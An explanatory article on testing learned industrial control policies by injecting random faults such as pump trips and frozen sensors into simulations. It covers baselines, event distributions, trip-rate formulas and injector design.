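# Testing learned control policies with random incidents in simulated industrial systems

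## What is a learned control policy, and what does it mean to inject random events into its simulator?

A learned control policy is a rule, fitted by machine learning, that maps what a controller observes in an industrial plant to its next action. One way to test such a policy is to run it in a simulation of the plant while a program triggers random incidents, such as a pump stopping, a sensor freezing or a feed line closing. Engineers call this deliberate triggering of incidents event injection. The tester chooses the incidents' probabilities, durations and severities beforehand and records how well the plant keeps running. Event injection draws on two older practices. Around 1990, reliability engineers were already deliberately breaking computers to test their safeguards, and since 1993 control engineers have shared a simulated chemical plant with a numbered list of faults they can switch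 on.

### The control loop

In a system that supplies chilled water to a factory, a chiller cools the water, a pump pushes it through pipes to the machines, and the warmed water comes back. A second pump is on standby. Sensors measure the flow and the water temperature on either side of the chiller. Once a minute the controller, a computer program, reads these measurements and calculates how hard the chiller should work and how fast the pumps should turn. The actuators, here the compressor and the pump motors, carry out these commands. Control engineers call everything that responds to the actuators the plant, including the water, the pipes and the heat of the machines. The plant's response changes the next measurements, so engineers call this a loop. The plant is in nominal conditions as long as all the equipment works and the load stays within its usual range.

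Now the duty pump trips: a protective switch cuts power to its motor, and the water stops flowing. The water standing in the chiller gets colder while the machines in the factory heat up. Until now, a low temperature at the chiller outlet had always been a sign of too much cooling, so a controller that relies on that reading will turn the chiller down. This keeps the chiller from freezing but doesn't cool the machines, which need the standby pump to restore the flow.

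Testers compare learned policies with two conventional kinds of controller. One is the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, which sets the actuator using a weighted sum of the current gap between the desired and measured values, the gap accumulated over time and the rate at which the gap is changing. It needs no model of the plant, and it is the standard bottom layer of industrial control, according to *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024).

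Model predictive control uses a mathematical model of the plant to predict the results of different sequences of actions over a fixed period ahead, and picks the sequence that minimizes a cost function. The controller carries out only the first action, then takes new measurements and repeats the calculation, as Ahmed, Khorasgani and Biswas (2020) explain in *Comparison of Model Predictive and Reinforcement Learning Methods for Fault Tolerant Control*.

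### Training by reward

Most learned policies in this field come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to a numerical reward. The state is everything about the plant that affects what happens next, including temperatures, flows, the load and the wear in a pump bearing. The controller usually observes only part of it. At each step the policy picks an action, the simulator computes the next state, and a formula returns the reward. For the cooling plant, the reward might be minus the cost of electricity, minus a penalty for every degree by which the water is too warm. An episode is a run from a starting state to a stopping point, such as the end of one simulated day, and training may take many thousands of episodes.

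The aim is the highest total reward over time, not the highest reward at the next step. Many algorithms therefore estimate a value Q for each action *a* in each state *s*:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. E is the average over random outcomes, and γ, usually a little below 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. Once the estimates are good, the policy is to take the action with the highest Q. Other algorithms directly adjust the policy, typically a neural network that maps measurements to commands.

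The simulator's randomness comes from a random number generator, an algorithm that always produces the same sequence of numbers from the same starting number, called the random seed. A tester can replay a simulated day exactly, including every sensor reading, by reusing its seed, or get a different day by changing the seed.

Nearly all the computing for a learned policy happens before it is deployed. Model predictive control has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, while a trained policy only has to evaluate a function. However, Lawrence and colleagues note that the policy is optimal on the assumption that the plant in operation is identical to the one in training. A tripped pump breaks that assumption. Ahmed and colleagues explain that a fault changes how the plant responds, so the old Q values may no longer indicate the best action.

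### Noise, disturbances, faults and incidents

Measurement noise is the small random error in every sensor reading. It is always present, even in nominal conditions, and does not change the plant itself. Ahmed and colleagues, who simulated the fuel tanks of a C-130 cargo plane, produced it by multiplying each tank-level reading by a random number close to 1.

An incident is a change to the plant or its surroundings that starts during a run and that the controller did not cause. It is a disturbance if it changes an outside input while all the equipment still works, as when a heat wave arrives or a production line starts up and doubles the demand for cooling. When a sensor, actuator or machine stops working as designed, the incident is a fault. The tripped pump is a fault, and so were the simulated C-130's fuel leaks, which drained a tank at a rate proportional to the fuel left in it.

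The distinction is based on cause, and a controller may be unable to detect it. *On the Feasibility of Distinguishing Between Process Disturbances and Intrusions* (2017) gives an example from a simulated chemical plant, where the measured flow of a raw material drops abruptly in almost the same way whether the material runs out or an attacker shuts the valve on its line. A valve that failed shut would presumably look no different. Usage also varies between fields. In much of the literature on chemical plants, "disturbance" covers everything on the list, including sticking valves.

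### Robust to what?

A control policy is robust if it keeps performing acceptably when conditions leave the normal range. A claim of robustness needs to specify those conditions, because a policy can be robust to some and not others. For example, a cooling policy may perform acceptably through every pump trip shorter than ten minutes but fail the first time a temperature sensor gets stuck at one reading.

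A recent attempt to make this exact comes from Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, a method for deciding whether a trained policy is fit for use. Let D be the event distribution, the probabilities from which the tester draws conditions *x* for a run. Let f(x) be the policy's score under those conditions and h the lowest acceptable score. The policy passes if

P[ f(x) < h ] ≤ ε, with x drawn from D.

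The score starts at 1 and loses points for breaches of the safety limits, the severity of the worst outcomes and slow recovery. Jang and colleagues set h at 0.8 and ε at 5%. Their "deployment contract" includes D, ε and a trusted conventional controller to fall back on, and their statistical guarantee holds only relative to that contract.

In their contract, 70% of the draws are nominal and 30% are stressed, and this split can decide whether a policy passes. Suppose a policy never fails in nominal conditions but fails in 15% of the stressed ones. Its overall failure rate is 4.5%, so it passes. With an even split, the rate would be 7.5% and the same policy would fail. A claim of robustness is therefore hard to interpret without a clear description of D.

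### Where the method comes from

A computer built to survive hardware failures may run for years without one, so its makers cannot wait for a failure to test its protections. *Fault injection for dependability validation* (Arlat, Aguera and colleagues, 1990) proposed causing physical faults in a prototype instead. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, for example, researchers put a small two-processor computer in a vacuum chamber and exposed one processor to heavy-ion radiation. The other served as a reference, so any difference between them revealed an error. *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, 1997) describes this experiment and others, along with a typical set-up, which has a library of faults (type, place and time), an injector, a generator of ordinary work for the computer, and a monitor. A test on a simulated cooling plant has much the same parts,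 with pump trips in the library and cooling demand as the ordinary work. For systems still being designed, engineers injected faults in simulation, drawing them from a distribution fixed in advance.

Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, added advice that applies directly here. Testers should sample faults statistically from those they expect in operation, and should run many experiments. They should also remember that the result is a conditional probability, the chance that the system copes given that a fault occurs. Working out how reliable the system is also requires knowing how often the fault occurs. If a cooling policy mishandles one pump trip in ten, a plant with a trip every two years can expect trouble about once in twenty years, while a plant with a trip every month can expect it more than once a year.

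Control engineering got its shared test case in the same year, when Downs and Vogel (1993) published *A plant-wide industrial process control problem*. It describes a simulated chemical plant, now known as the Tennessee Eastman process, which is modeled on a real process. The plant has a reactor, a separator and a recycle stream, with 12 valves to adjust and 41 measurements. It came with 20 preset disturbances that the user could switch on. The table in *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026) sorts them by form. Some are sudden steps, such as a step in a feed temperature, others are random variation, one is a slow drift in the reaction kinetics, and two are sticking cooling-water valves. The remaining five are labeled "unknown".

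In this scheme the user chooses which disturbances occur, and chance affects only how some of them unfold. The original program used one random number generator for both the measurement noise and the random disturbances. In later simulation software the number of noise draws depended on the numerical solver, so two researchers who switched on the same disturbance could unknowingly get different versions of it. Bathelt, Ricker and Jelali (2015) traced the problem in *Revision of the Tennessee Eastman Process Model* and gave noise and disturbances separate random streams. They also let the user set the seed and scale each disturbance between 0 and 100%, and they added eight disturbances, for a total of 28. *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) describes another add-on for setting when a fault starts and ends.

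Unlike the computer engineers and Downs and Vogel, the Siemens researchers who released the Industrial Benchmark in 2016–17 had learned policies in mind. In *A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems*, Hein, Depeweg and colleagues (2017) argue that a benchmark was needed because nobody knows beforehand how a learning algorithm will behave, experiments on complex and expensive machinery can be costly, and industrial control had no test bed of its own. In *Introduction to the "Industrial Benchmark"*, Hein, Hentschel and colleagues (2017) add that a simulation is faster, cheaper and safer, and that its internal state can be saved and restored at will, but they acknowledge that it may be too simple.

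The benchmark is meant to be hard in the ways that gas and wind turbines are hard, but it does not model an actual plant. The policy adjusts three controls named velocity, gain and shift. It is penalized for consumption and fatigue, and lowering one tends to raise the other. It observes six quantities, while a full description of the state takes twenty. One of the six, the "setpoint", represents an external factor such as the wind speed or the load on a power station, and the policy cannot change it. In one mode the setpoint moves at random, holding each rate of change for between 1 and 100 steps. This movement is already a disturbance drawn from a stated distribution. The benchmark also has a runaway effect in which fatigue suddenly climbs, but its probability depends on how the policy has set the controls, so it does not count as an incident in the sense used here. Some newer industrial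 simulators include random breakdowns.

### The basic procedure

Details differ from one test to the next, but the core is the same five steps.

1. Train the policy in the simulator, and record whether the training runs contained incidents and of what types.
2. Fix the policy. Learning stops, and the same rule controls every test run. (The controllers of Ahmed and colleagues keep learning after a leak. In that case the learning procedure is under test as well, and it is the procedure that has to stay fixed.)
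3. Draw the incidents from the event distribution: which type, where, when, for how long and how severe. One draw for the cooling plant might be "duty pump trips at minute 412, out for 35 minutes".
4. Run the simulation with the policy in charge, apply each incident at its appointed time, and log the measurements, the actions and any breach of a limit.
5. Compare the result with two others: the same run without the incident, and the same run, incident included, under a baseline controller such as PID or model predictive control. Weather, demand and sensor noise should be identical in all of them, which is where separate random streams earn their keep.

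Both comparisons in the last step are necessary. Suppose the learned policy keeps the water cold enough for 92% of a day on which the pump trips. The incident-free run shows how much of the shortfall is due to the trip. If the policy manages 99.5% without the trip, the trip lowered the result by 7.5 points, but if the day was hot and the policy manages only 93% without it, the trip made little difference. The baseline helps show whether a 7.5-point drop is a weakness of the policy or just what happens when a pump trips. If a PID controller drops from 98% to 96% on the same day, it is slightly worse than the policy in normal operation but clearly better in this incident.

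## Why is a good score under normal operation weak evidence of robustness?

A policy can run the simulated cooling plant almost perfectly for a year with no pump trips, then fail within minutes of the first one. An average score gives little weight to rare days, a policy trained without incidents has not encountered the states that follow one, and optimisation may remove the reserves needed to handle an incident. The first reason is a matter of arithmetic and experiments support the second, but there is little evidence that optimisation removes reserves.

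### Averages hide rare failures

Suppose a pump trips on 1.2% of days, or about four days a year. Controller A scores 100 on every normal day and 0 on every day with a trip. Controller B scores 98 every day, trip or no trip. Their averages are:

A: 0.988 × 100 + 0.012 × 0 = 98.8

B: 98

Policy A scores higher, although it fails every time a pump trips. It keeps its lead as long as trips happen on fewer than 2% of days, and in a test without trips the lead grows to two points.

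Training has the same bias. Reinforcement learning optimises for average reward, so it would favour A even if pump trips occurred in the training runs at their natural frequency. If the score of 0 for a failed day represents a day's lost production, A may be the better choice. If it represents a wrecked chiller, 0 is far too high, but the score would have to be below about −67 for B to have the higher average.

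Counting failures instead of averaging scores does not necessarily help. Policy A fails on only 1.2% of days, so it would pass under the 5% failure limit that Jang and colleagues used if the tester drew days at their natural frequency. Reporting the days with incidents separately does help, because A scores 0 on them and B scores 98. To collect enough of these days, the tester has to simulate many more days or make pumps trip more often than they do in reality.

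Controllers can also score equally well under normal operation but differ in robustness. In *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (2026), a learned controller and a conventional model-based one for a walking robot both completed every undisturbed run. Across 60 kinds of disturbance, the learned controller survived 77.29% of runs on average and the conventional one 50.35%.

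### Training never visits the states that follow an incident

Training adjusts a neural network only in response to situations in the training runs. If the duty pump never trips in those runs, the water always flows at close to its usual rate, and the machines are always cool when the water at the chiller outlet is cold. The network learns commands that suit these combinations of readings.

A pump trip breaks that link between cold water and cool machines. The network still produces a command, because it is a formula that returns a number for any input. But training never rewarded or penalized any command in this state, so the number depends on how the fitted formula happens to continue beyond its data. A bad command can push the plant into a state even further from anything in training.

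Algorithms that estimate Q values also have no check on their estimates in states that training has not visited. A policy that picks the action with the highest estimated Q will therefore tend to pick one whose value is overestimated.

In machine learning, a distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a policy was trained in and those it meets later. It can occur without a fault. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) discusses a warehouse policy that can both buy and remove stock. If every training run began with empty shelves, the policy would seldom or never be heavily overstocked, so it could not learn when to remove goods. The researchers therefore started each run with a random amount of stock. They did not train a second policy from empty shelves for comparison, so the benefit of this choice was argued but not tested.

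A spacecraft experiment shows how hard it is to guess which states training has covered. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry* (2026), policies learned to steer a simulated vehicle with flaps and thrusters. Every training run used the same starting angle, vehicle mass and flap actuators. Under these conditions, the best learned policies beat the conventional controller. When the researchers shifted the starting angle by up to 10 degrees, the learned policies became considerably less stable than the conventional controller.

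When the researchers then slowed the flap actuators to imitate a failure, the result reversed. The conventional controller's performance dropped sharply once the actuators responded at less than about half their normal speed, while the purely learned policies held up better. The researchers suspect that this is a by-product of exploration. During training, the algorithm randomly varies its own commands, which may have prepared the policies for flaps that do not move exactly as commanded. The nominal scores did not reveal either the weakness or the strength.

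### Five kelvin outside the training range

In a small experiment on a simulated chemical reactor, the ranking of two learned policies reversed. The experiment comes from *PC-Gym* (Bloor, Torraca and colleagues, 2024), a software library for testing learned controllers on chemical processes. The reactor is a stirred tank in which one substance turns into another while water flowing through a coil cools the mixture. The policy has to keep the reactor at 340 K by setting the temperature of the cooling water.

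In each training run the feed entered at 350 K. After 20 time steps its temperature jumped to a value drawn uniformly at random between 330 and 370 K, and after 40 steps it returned to 350 K. The researchers trained one policy for 50,000 steps with each of two standard algorithms. SAC (soft actor-critic) rewards some randomness in the policy's actions during training, to encourage exploration. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) learns a policy that always gives the same command for the same readings, and explores by adding noise to that command.

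Each policy was compared with an ideal controller, a model predictive controller that had a perfect model of the reactor and was given the disturbance in advance. A policy's "optimality gap" is the ideal controller's total reward minus the policy's own, so smaller is better. Over ten draws from the training range, the average gap was 76.58 for SAC and 138.97 for DDPG. Neither policy was very good, and in the plotted example, a jump to 363 K, both were off target throughout the run. But SAC responded to the disturbance more forcefully than DDPG, and more effectively.

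Then the researchers raised the feed to 375 K, just 5 K above the training range. SAC's forceful response was now too strong, and the reactor temperature spiked. Its gap rose to 525.08, compared with 408.3 for DDPG, reversing the order of the two policies.

This result is tentative, because Bloor and colleagues were demonstrating their software rather than carrying out a statistical study. They tested only one temperature outside the training range, and with one policy per algorithm, the reversal may be due to luck in the two training runs. It may also be due to the size of the temperature jump rather than to leaving the training range. The test temperature, 375 K, is 25 K from the usual feed temperature, while a random draw from the training range is only 10 K away on average. Larger jumps are harder for any controller, and the order may already have reversed at, say, 368 K, inside the training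 range. An average over ten draws could easily have hidden that.

Even so, if a ranking can reverse just outside the range of disturbances that both policies trained on, a ranking from runs with no disturbances deserves even less trust. In an earlier test without disturbances, where the reactor had to follow a changing target, DDPG did better than SAC (a gap of 0.008 against 0.014, on a different scale). That test used separately trained policies and a different task, so the comparison is not clean. But someone choosing an algorithm would have picked DDPG after the nominal test, SAC after the ten draws and DDPG again after the jump to 375 K.

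Rankings do not always change this much. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani, 2025) compared four learned controllers with a conventional one calculated from a model of the plant. In one test, the controllers had to position two masses joined by a spring, first in ideal conditions and then with noise and an outside disturbance. The paper reports a "dramatic shift in performance rankings", but its figures for squared tracking error put the five controllers in the same order both times, with the conventional one first. How smoothly the controllers moved the actuator changed more, with DDPG going from third smoothest to last. The disturbances were mild, raising the squared error by only 5–8%, so it is not surprising that the order by tracking error stayed the same.

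### Does optimisation remove the slack?

Slack is capacity that a plant does not need on a normal day, such as stored energy, buffer stock or a standby pump kept ready to start. Suppose the cooling plant can keep a tank of chilled water in reserve. Keeping it cold costs $20 a day in electricity and saves $5,000 worth of product whenever the pump trips. If the pump trips on 1.2% of days, the tank saves an average of $60 a day, which is more than it costs. In training runs without trips, the tank saves nothing, and letting it warm up raises the reward by $20 a day. A good enough algorithm will therefore find a policy that lets it warm up. The policy will still keep some slack for ordinary swings in demand, but not necessarily enough for a pump trip.

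This argument holds only if slack reduces performance on normal days and helps on bad ones. Home batteries provide good evidence that it does. An electricity supplier can save money by discharging its customers' batteries when the market price is high, but that energy is then unavailable if the power fails. In *Adaptive Reliability Reserves for Residential Battery Fleets*, Vemula and Gajula (2026) simulated 100 homes using Houston's actual electricity prices and outage records for 2024. They counted an outage as covered if the battery met all of the home's demand for the first five hours or until power returned, whichever was sooner.

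| Rule for the reserve | Outages covered | Supplier's yearly margin per home, compared with the 20% rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep 20% | 75.0% | – |
| Keep 10%, more when the forecast outage risk reaches 10% | 86.5% | +$10.20 |
| Always keep 50% | 94.0% | −$79.50 |
| Hold the charge near 90% | 95.8% | −$104.30 |

Among the fixed rules, those with more reserve had better coverage but earned less money. The forecast-based rule did better than the 20% rule on both counts, which suggests that reserve can cost little if it is held only when needed. But that advantage is uncertain, because the confidence interval for the gain in coverage includes zero, and in a replay of 2025 the forecast rule covered slightly fewer outages than the 20% rule.

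These figures do not show that training without incidents removes slack, because Vemula and Gajula trained their policies by reinforcement learning on runs that included outages. They also deliberately drew half of the proposed runs from around recorded ones.

Other evidence is indirect, because it comes from a test without an incident. Bloor and colleagues trained one policy to follow a target concentration in the reactor, with no penalty for leaving a temperature band of 321–327 K. The policy followed the target partly by breaking the temperature limits. Adding a penalty cut the reported rate of violations from 7.27% to 0.03%. In this case, optimisation used up a safety margin that the reward did not protect.

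Agyei and colleagues measured the gain margin, which is how much more strongly a plant could respond to commands before the control loop becomes unstable. On their reactor problem, the learned controllers were faster than the conventional one, but an increase of roughly 25–35% would have destabilised them, while the conventional controller could have tolerated a hundredfold increase. The learned controllers seem to have gained speed there by giving up some of that margin. On the two-mass problem, however, the conventional controller was the fastest and still had by far the largest gain margin.

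*Two-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Operations* (Cho, Stoll and colleagues, 2026) applied reinforcement learning to restocking and pricing at a used-car business. Its method earned the highest average profit both without shocks and when demand and supply were disrupted together, and it kept more stock during the recovery. High profits in calm conditions evidently don't have to come at the expense of resilience. But the method is designed to adapt its decision rules as conditions change, so the result is weak evidence about a fixed policy trained only in calm conditions.

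The idea that training under normal operation leads a policy to hold less reserve is therefore still a hypothesis. One test, which none of these studies ran, would be to train the same algorithm twice with the same reward, once with incidents and once without, and compare how much reserve the two policies hold on normal days.

### Doesn't every controller do worse in an incident?

It usually does, which is why the basic procedure includes a baseline controller. The informative quantity is the policy's loss relative to that baseline in the same incident *x*:

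relative loss = S_baseline(x) − S_policy(x)

Here S is the score. If the relative loss is positive, the baseline handled the incident better, so the severity of the incident cannot fully explain the learned policy's loss.

In the battery study, Vemula and Gajula trained a policy ten times and selected the one that did best on the 2024 data. It covered 96.3% of outages, against 75.0% for the rule of always keeping 20%. They then tested it on winter storm Uri, which hit Texas in February 2021 and which they had kept out of training. The policy's coverage fell to 69.7%, while the 20% rule covered 90.9%. The learned policy had gone from 21 points ahead of a very simple rule to 21 points behind it. Without the rule's result, the drop could have been mistaken for an unavoidable effect of an extreme storm, which is why the baseline has to be tested on the same incident. This is one policy in one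 storm, and training was erratic (coverage on the 2024 data ranged from 31.1% to 96.3% across the ten runs), so the result doesn't show that learned policies in general do worse.

The size of a policy's drop in score can mislead even when it is compared with a baseline's drop. If the policy falls from 99 to 90 and the baseline from 92 to 88, the policy has lost more than twice as much, but it is still the better controller during the incident, with a relative loss of 88 − 90 = −2.

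Sometimes the baseline and the policy both fail, and the tester would like to know whether any controller could have done better. An ideal controller helps here. Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026), in *To Learn or Not to Learn*, use one to decide whether reinforcement learning is worth trying on a given plant. They draw random disturbances from ranges estimated from measurements, and run two model predictive controllers through them. One assumes that there will be no disturbance, and the other knows the whole sequence in advance. If their costs are c and c*, the "knowledge advantage" is

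κ = average of (1 − c*/c)

If the ordinary controller's cost is 125 and the cost of a controller that knows every disturbance in advance is 100, κ is 0.2. When κ is close to zero, knowing about the disturbances would barely have helped. The same calculation would be useful for incidents. If a pump trip leads to a high cost even for a controller that knew it was coming, a policy's bad score on that day is not evidence against the policy. A large κ is harder to interpret, because no real controller can see the future. Part of the gap that Bloor and colleagues measured for both of their policies arises because neither policy could know that the feed temperature was about to jump.

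All of this depends on a decent baseline, which many studies lack. Schulte and colleagues point out that researchers often apply reinforcement learning to control problems without comparing it to a model-based controller. *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (2026) reports that the baseline in research on heating and cooling plants is often just a fixed set point, such as a constant water temperature, not a well-tuned rule. A learned policy that beats a fixed set point during a pump trip may still be worse than what a competent engineer would have installed.

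### What nominal tests are still needed for

In the example with controllers A and B, 98.8% of days are normal, and a policy that wastes electricity on all of them is not worth installing however well it handles a trip. Nominal tests measure that waste. *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* measures how much room for improvement a good conventional rule leaves and what fraction of it the learned policy captures. If the rule is already close to the best possible result, a learned policy can gain little in normal operation to offset any new risk in an incident.

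Nominal tests provide incident-free runs for comparison. Engineers also need them when adding a safeguard, because a safeguard can do harm when nothing is wrong. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) treats leaving normal behaviour alone when there is no fault as a key requirement for a controller that learns to correct for faults after the original training. In the battery study, the safeguard was an override that charges the batteries whenever there is a storm warning. In simulated false alarms, it cost up to $105.30 per home over 48 hours, which tests with real outages alone would not have revealed.

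A test under normal operation is less suitable than one with injected failures for deciding which safeguards to keep. In one simulated power grid, a control rule looked useless until the testers injected failures.

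## How is a random incident specified and put into the simulation?

The tester writes a specification for the random incidents before the test. A program called the injector draws incidents from this specification and applies them to the running simulation. Small errors in the specification or the injector can make a policy look much better or worse than it is.

### The fields of a specification

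To specify a random incident, the tester has to choose its type, target, start, duration and severity, what happens at repair, how many incidents may overlap, how they depend on the plant and on each other, and whether the controller gets any notice. An instruction such as "make the pump trip at random" leaves many of these choices unspecified.

An incident's type and target determine what fails and where. For cooling plants, *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) provides a ready-made list. It describes a chilled-water plant simulator built at the AI company DeepMind and the Industrial Task Suite, a framework for setting control problems on the simulator. The suite has four scenarios, each based on a problem the researchers had seen in real industrial systems.

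| Scenario | What happens | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen sensors | Selected sensors keep showing the same reading for a random time | Coping with missing information |
| Sensor drift | Randomly chosen readings pick up an error that carries over from step to step | Coping with partly false information |
| Frozen controls | Selected controls stop responding for a random time | Noticing that an action has no effect and switching to another |
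| Changing dynamics | Settings of the simulation change during the run | Coping with changes outside the policy's control, such as the weather |

The published experiments compared three learning algorithms on simpler tasks, such as choosing how many chillers to run, in episodes of only ten steps. They did not include frozen sensors, drifting sensors or frozen controls, so the paper is useful as a test design but contains no evidence about how policies cope with these faults. DeepMind did not release the code.

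An incident can start at a fixed time, at a random time or when the plant reaches a certain state. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for programs that detect faults, starts every fault at step 166 of a 500-step run. This gives every run a fault-free stretch for comparison, but tests faults at only one moment. Random starts spread the incidents over quiet and busy hours. A state trigger is useful when the incident's timing matters. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for simulated robot arms, changes the scene when the robot's hand first comes near the object it is about to grasp. The equivalent for the cooling plant might be to trip the pump when demand passes 90% of capacity.

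The tester can draw the incident's duration when it starts, or make the repair a separate event. In *When Does Hierarchy Help?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulate a factory in which a broken machine stays out of service until its repair event, then either resumes the interrupted work or stands idle. How long a pump incident lasts also depends on how the pump restarts. If it restarts by itself after 35 minutes, the incident lasts 35 minutes. If it needs a command, a policy that has never had to restart a pump may leave it off, and the water may stand still for the rest of the day.

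Severity is best given in physical units, such as the percentage of flow lost for a pump. Mittag and colleagues give each fault a severity between 0 and 1, but two faults with the same number are not necessarily equally severe. At 0.5, one fault makes every change in the state 1.75 times as large, while another delays the readings by five steps. *EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026), a tool for injecting faults into robot simulations, defines the settings of each fault separately instead of using a common scale of low, medium and high.

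The fields for overlap and dependence determine whether the test includes combinations of incidents. Suppose a pump trip and a frozen sensor each have a 1.2% chance of starting on any given day. If they are independent, both start on the same day about once in 19 years. Now suppose one pump trip in twenty comes from a dip in the supply voltage that also freezes the sensor. Both then start on the same day about once in four years. If incidents are all drawn independently, the test will almost never include this combination.

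The last field specifies the information the controller receives about the incident. In a real plant, a tripped motor usually sets off an alarm, but a frozen sensor usually doesn't. A fair test of a pump trip can therefore include an alarm signal in the policy's observations, as long as the baseline controller also receives it. In Wang and colleagues' simulated factory, language models schedule the work. They cannot see the queue of upcoming events, but a breakdown can trigger a request for a decision from one of them, and the information it receives can include the number of machines that are down.

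### How often incidents start

Suppose that the duty pump trips once per 2,000 hours of running on average, regardless of its age and load. Its event rate λ is then 1/2,000, or 0.0005 per hour. The chance that it runs for a time *t* without tripping is exp(−λt), so the chance of a trip during a time step of length Δt is

p = 1 − exp(−λΔt)

With 5-minute steps, Δt is 1/12 of an hour and p is about 0.0000417. At each step the injector draws a random number between 0 and 1, and trips the pump if the number is below p. A 24-hour episode has 288 steps. The chance of a trip during the episode is 1 − exp(−24/2,000), or about 1.2%, the figure used for controllers A and B in the previous section.

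A hundred such episodes contain 1.2 pump trips on average, and there is a 30% chance that they contain none. The simulator of Chervonyi and colleagues uses 5-minute steps and needs about ten seconds to compute each one, so a simulated day takes 48 minutes and a hundred days take 80 hours. Testers can save time by raising the trip rate, provided they correct for it when they calculate the results.

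Specifying λ is safer than specifying p, because if someone later shortens the time step from five minutes to one and leaves p unchanged, the pump will trip five times as often.

The injector can also draw the time of the next trip directly, which takes one random number instead of 288. If U is a random number between 0 and 1, the time to the next trip is

T = −ln(U) / λ

For example, U = 0.995 gives a trip after ten hours, and U = 0.5 gives one after 1,386 hours, long after the episode has ended.

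A constant rate implies that a pump fresh from an overhaul is as likely to trip today as one that has run for a year. That is reasonable for causes outside the pump, such as voltage dips or an operator pressing the wrong button. It is wrong for worn bearings. Reliability engineers often describe wear with a Weibull distribution, in which the rate depends on the running time *a* since the last overhaul:

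λ(a) = (k/η) · (a/η)^(k−1)

Here η is a time scale in hours and k sets how the rate changes with age. The rate is constant when k = 1 and rises when k is above 1. Taking k = 3 and η = 2,240 hours keeps the average life at 2,000 hours but makes the chance of a trip on any particular day depend on the pump's age. A pump that has already run for 2,000 hours has a 2.6% chance of tripping in the next 24 hours, compared with about one in 800,000 for a new pump. If every episode starts with a new pump, there will be practically no trips, so the tester also has to draw the pump's age at the start of each episode.

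For other equipment, load matters more than age. A motor that runs close to its limit gets hot, and its protective switch may trip. The specification could set the rate at one trip per 2,000 hours in normal operation and one per 500 hours above 90% of the rated load. This is simple if the load depends only on demand, but if it depends on how fast the policy runs the pump, the policy partly causes its own trips. Two controllers in the same test then no longer face the same incidents.

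One solution is to draw a random threshold, −ln(U), once for each run and use it for both controllers. The injector keeps a running total of λΔt and trips the pump when the total reaches the threshold. With a threshold of 0.03, a pump in normal operation trips after 60 hours and a heavily loaded one after 15. A policy that avoids trips by putting less load on the pump deserves credit, but avoiding trips is a different skill from handling them well, so the tester should report the number of trips and the losses per trip separately.

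### A specification for the cooling plant

A configuration file that specifies two types of incident might look like this. The numbers are invented, except for the pump's trip rate used above.

```
time step:              5 minutes
episode:                24 hours
incident seed:          1041   (not shared with weather, demand or noise)
most incidents at once: 2

incident: pump trip
    target:       duty pump
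    start:        random, once per 2,000 running hours
    duration:     random, 10 to 120 minutes, all equally likely
    severity:     100% of this pump's flow lost
    repair:       pump available again, waits for a start command
    only if:      duty pump is running
    linked to:    frozen sensor, starts with 1 trip in 20
    notice:       alarm signal to every controller

incident: frozen sensor
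    target:       chiller outlet temperature
    start:        random, once per 2,000 hours
    duration:     random, 1 to 12 hours, all equally likely
    severity:     reading stays at its last value
    repair:       true reading returns at once
    only if:      sensor is not already frozen
    linked to:    pump trip, as above
    notice:       none
```

Another team can use a file like this to repeat the test and to see what the test leaves out. This file, for example, includes no partial losses of flow and no failures of the standby pump.

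Factory simulators use similar files. *A Production Scheduling Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Real-World Constraints* (Hoss, Schelling and Klarmann, 2025) presents JobShopLab, an open-source simulator of a workshop where each job must visit certain machines in a fixed order. The user describes the jobs, machines and transport in a small configuration language, and an add-on makes machines break down with preset probabilities. As with the Industrial Task Suite, the published experiments did not use this feature. They compared a learned policy with two simple scheduling rules, first on the standard scheduling problem and then with limits on transport and storage.

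### Where an incident enters the simulation

A simulated run is a loop, and an incident can enter it in four places: the observation, the action, the outside inputs and the plant dynamics. In simplified code:

```
at the start of each episode:
    plant     = starting state
    incidents = new draw from the specification

at each step:
    active   = incidents now in progress
    readings = measure(plant)
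    seen     = alter(readings, active)             # observation
    command  = policy(seen)
    executed = alter(command, active)              # action
    inputs   = alter(weather and demand, active)   # outside inputs
    plant    = simulate(plant, executed, inputs, active)   # plant dynamics
    log active, readings, seen, command, executed, inputs, plant
```

A frozen sensor is simulated in the observation, so it changes the data the policy receives but does not directly affect the water. A stuck valve is simulated in the action, so the valve does not move when the policy sends a command. A heat wave changes the outside inputs. A pump trip belongs in the plant dynamics, because the flow through the pump has to fall to zero whatever speed the policy commands.

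Putting an incident in the wrong part of the simulation changes what is being tested. If the injector imitates a pump trip by setting only the flow reading to zero, the water keeps flowing and the machines stay cool. A policy that ignores the reading will then get a good score, although ignoring it during a real trip would be a serious mistake.

The score has to be based on the plant's true state, not on the observations the policy receives. If the outlet sensor sticks at an acceptable 7 °C, a score based on its readings will stay perfect even if the machines overheat.

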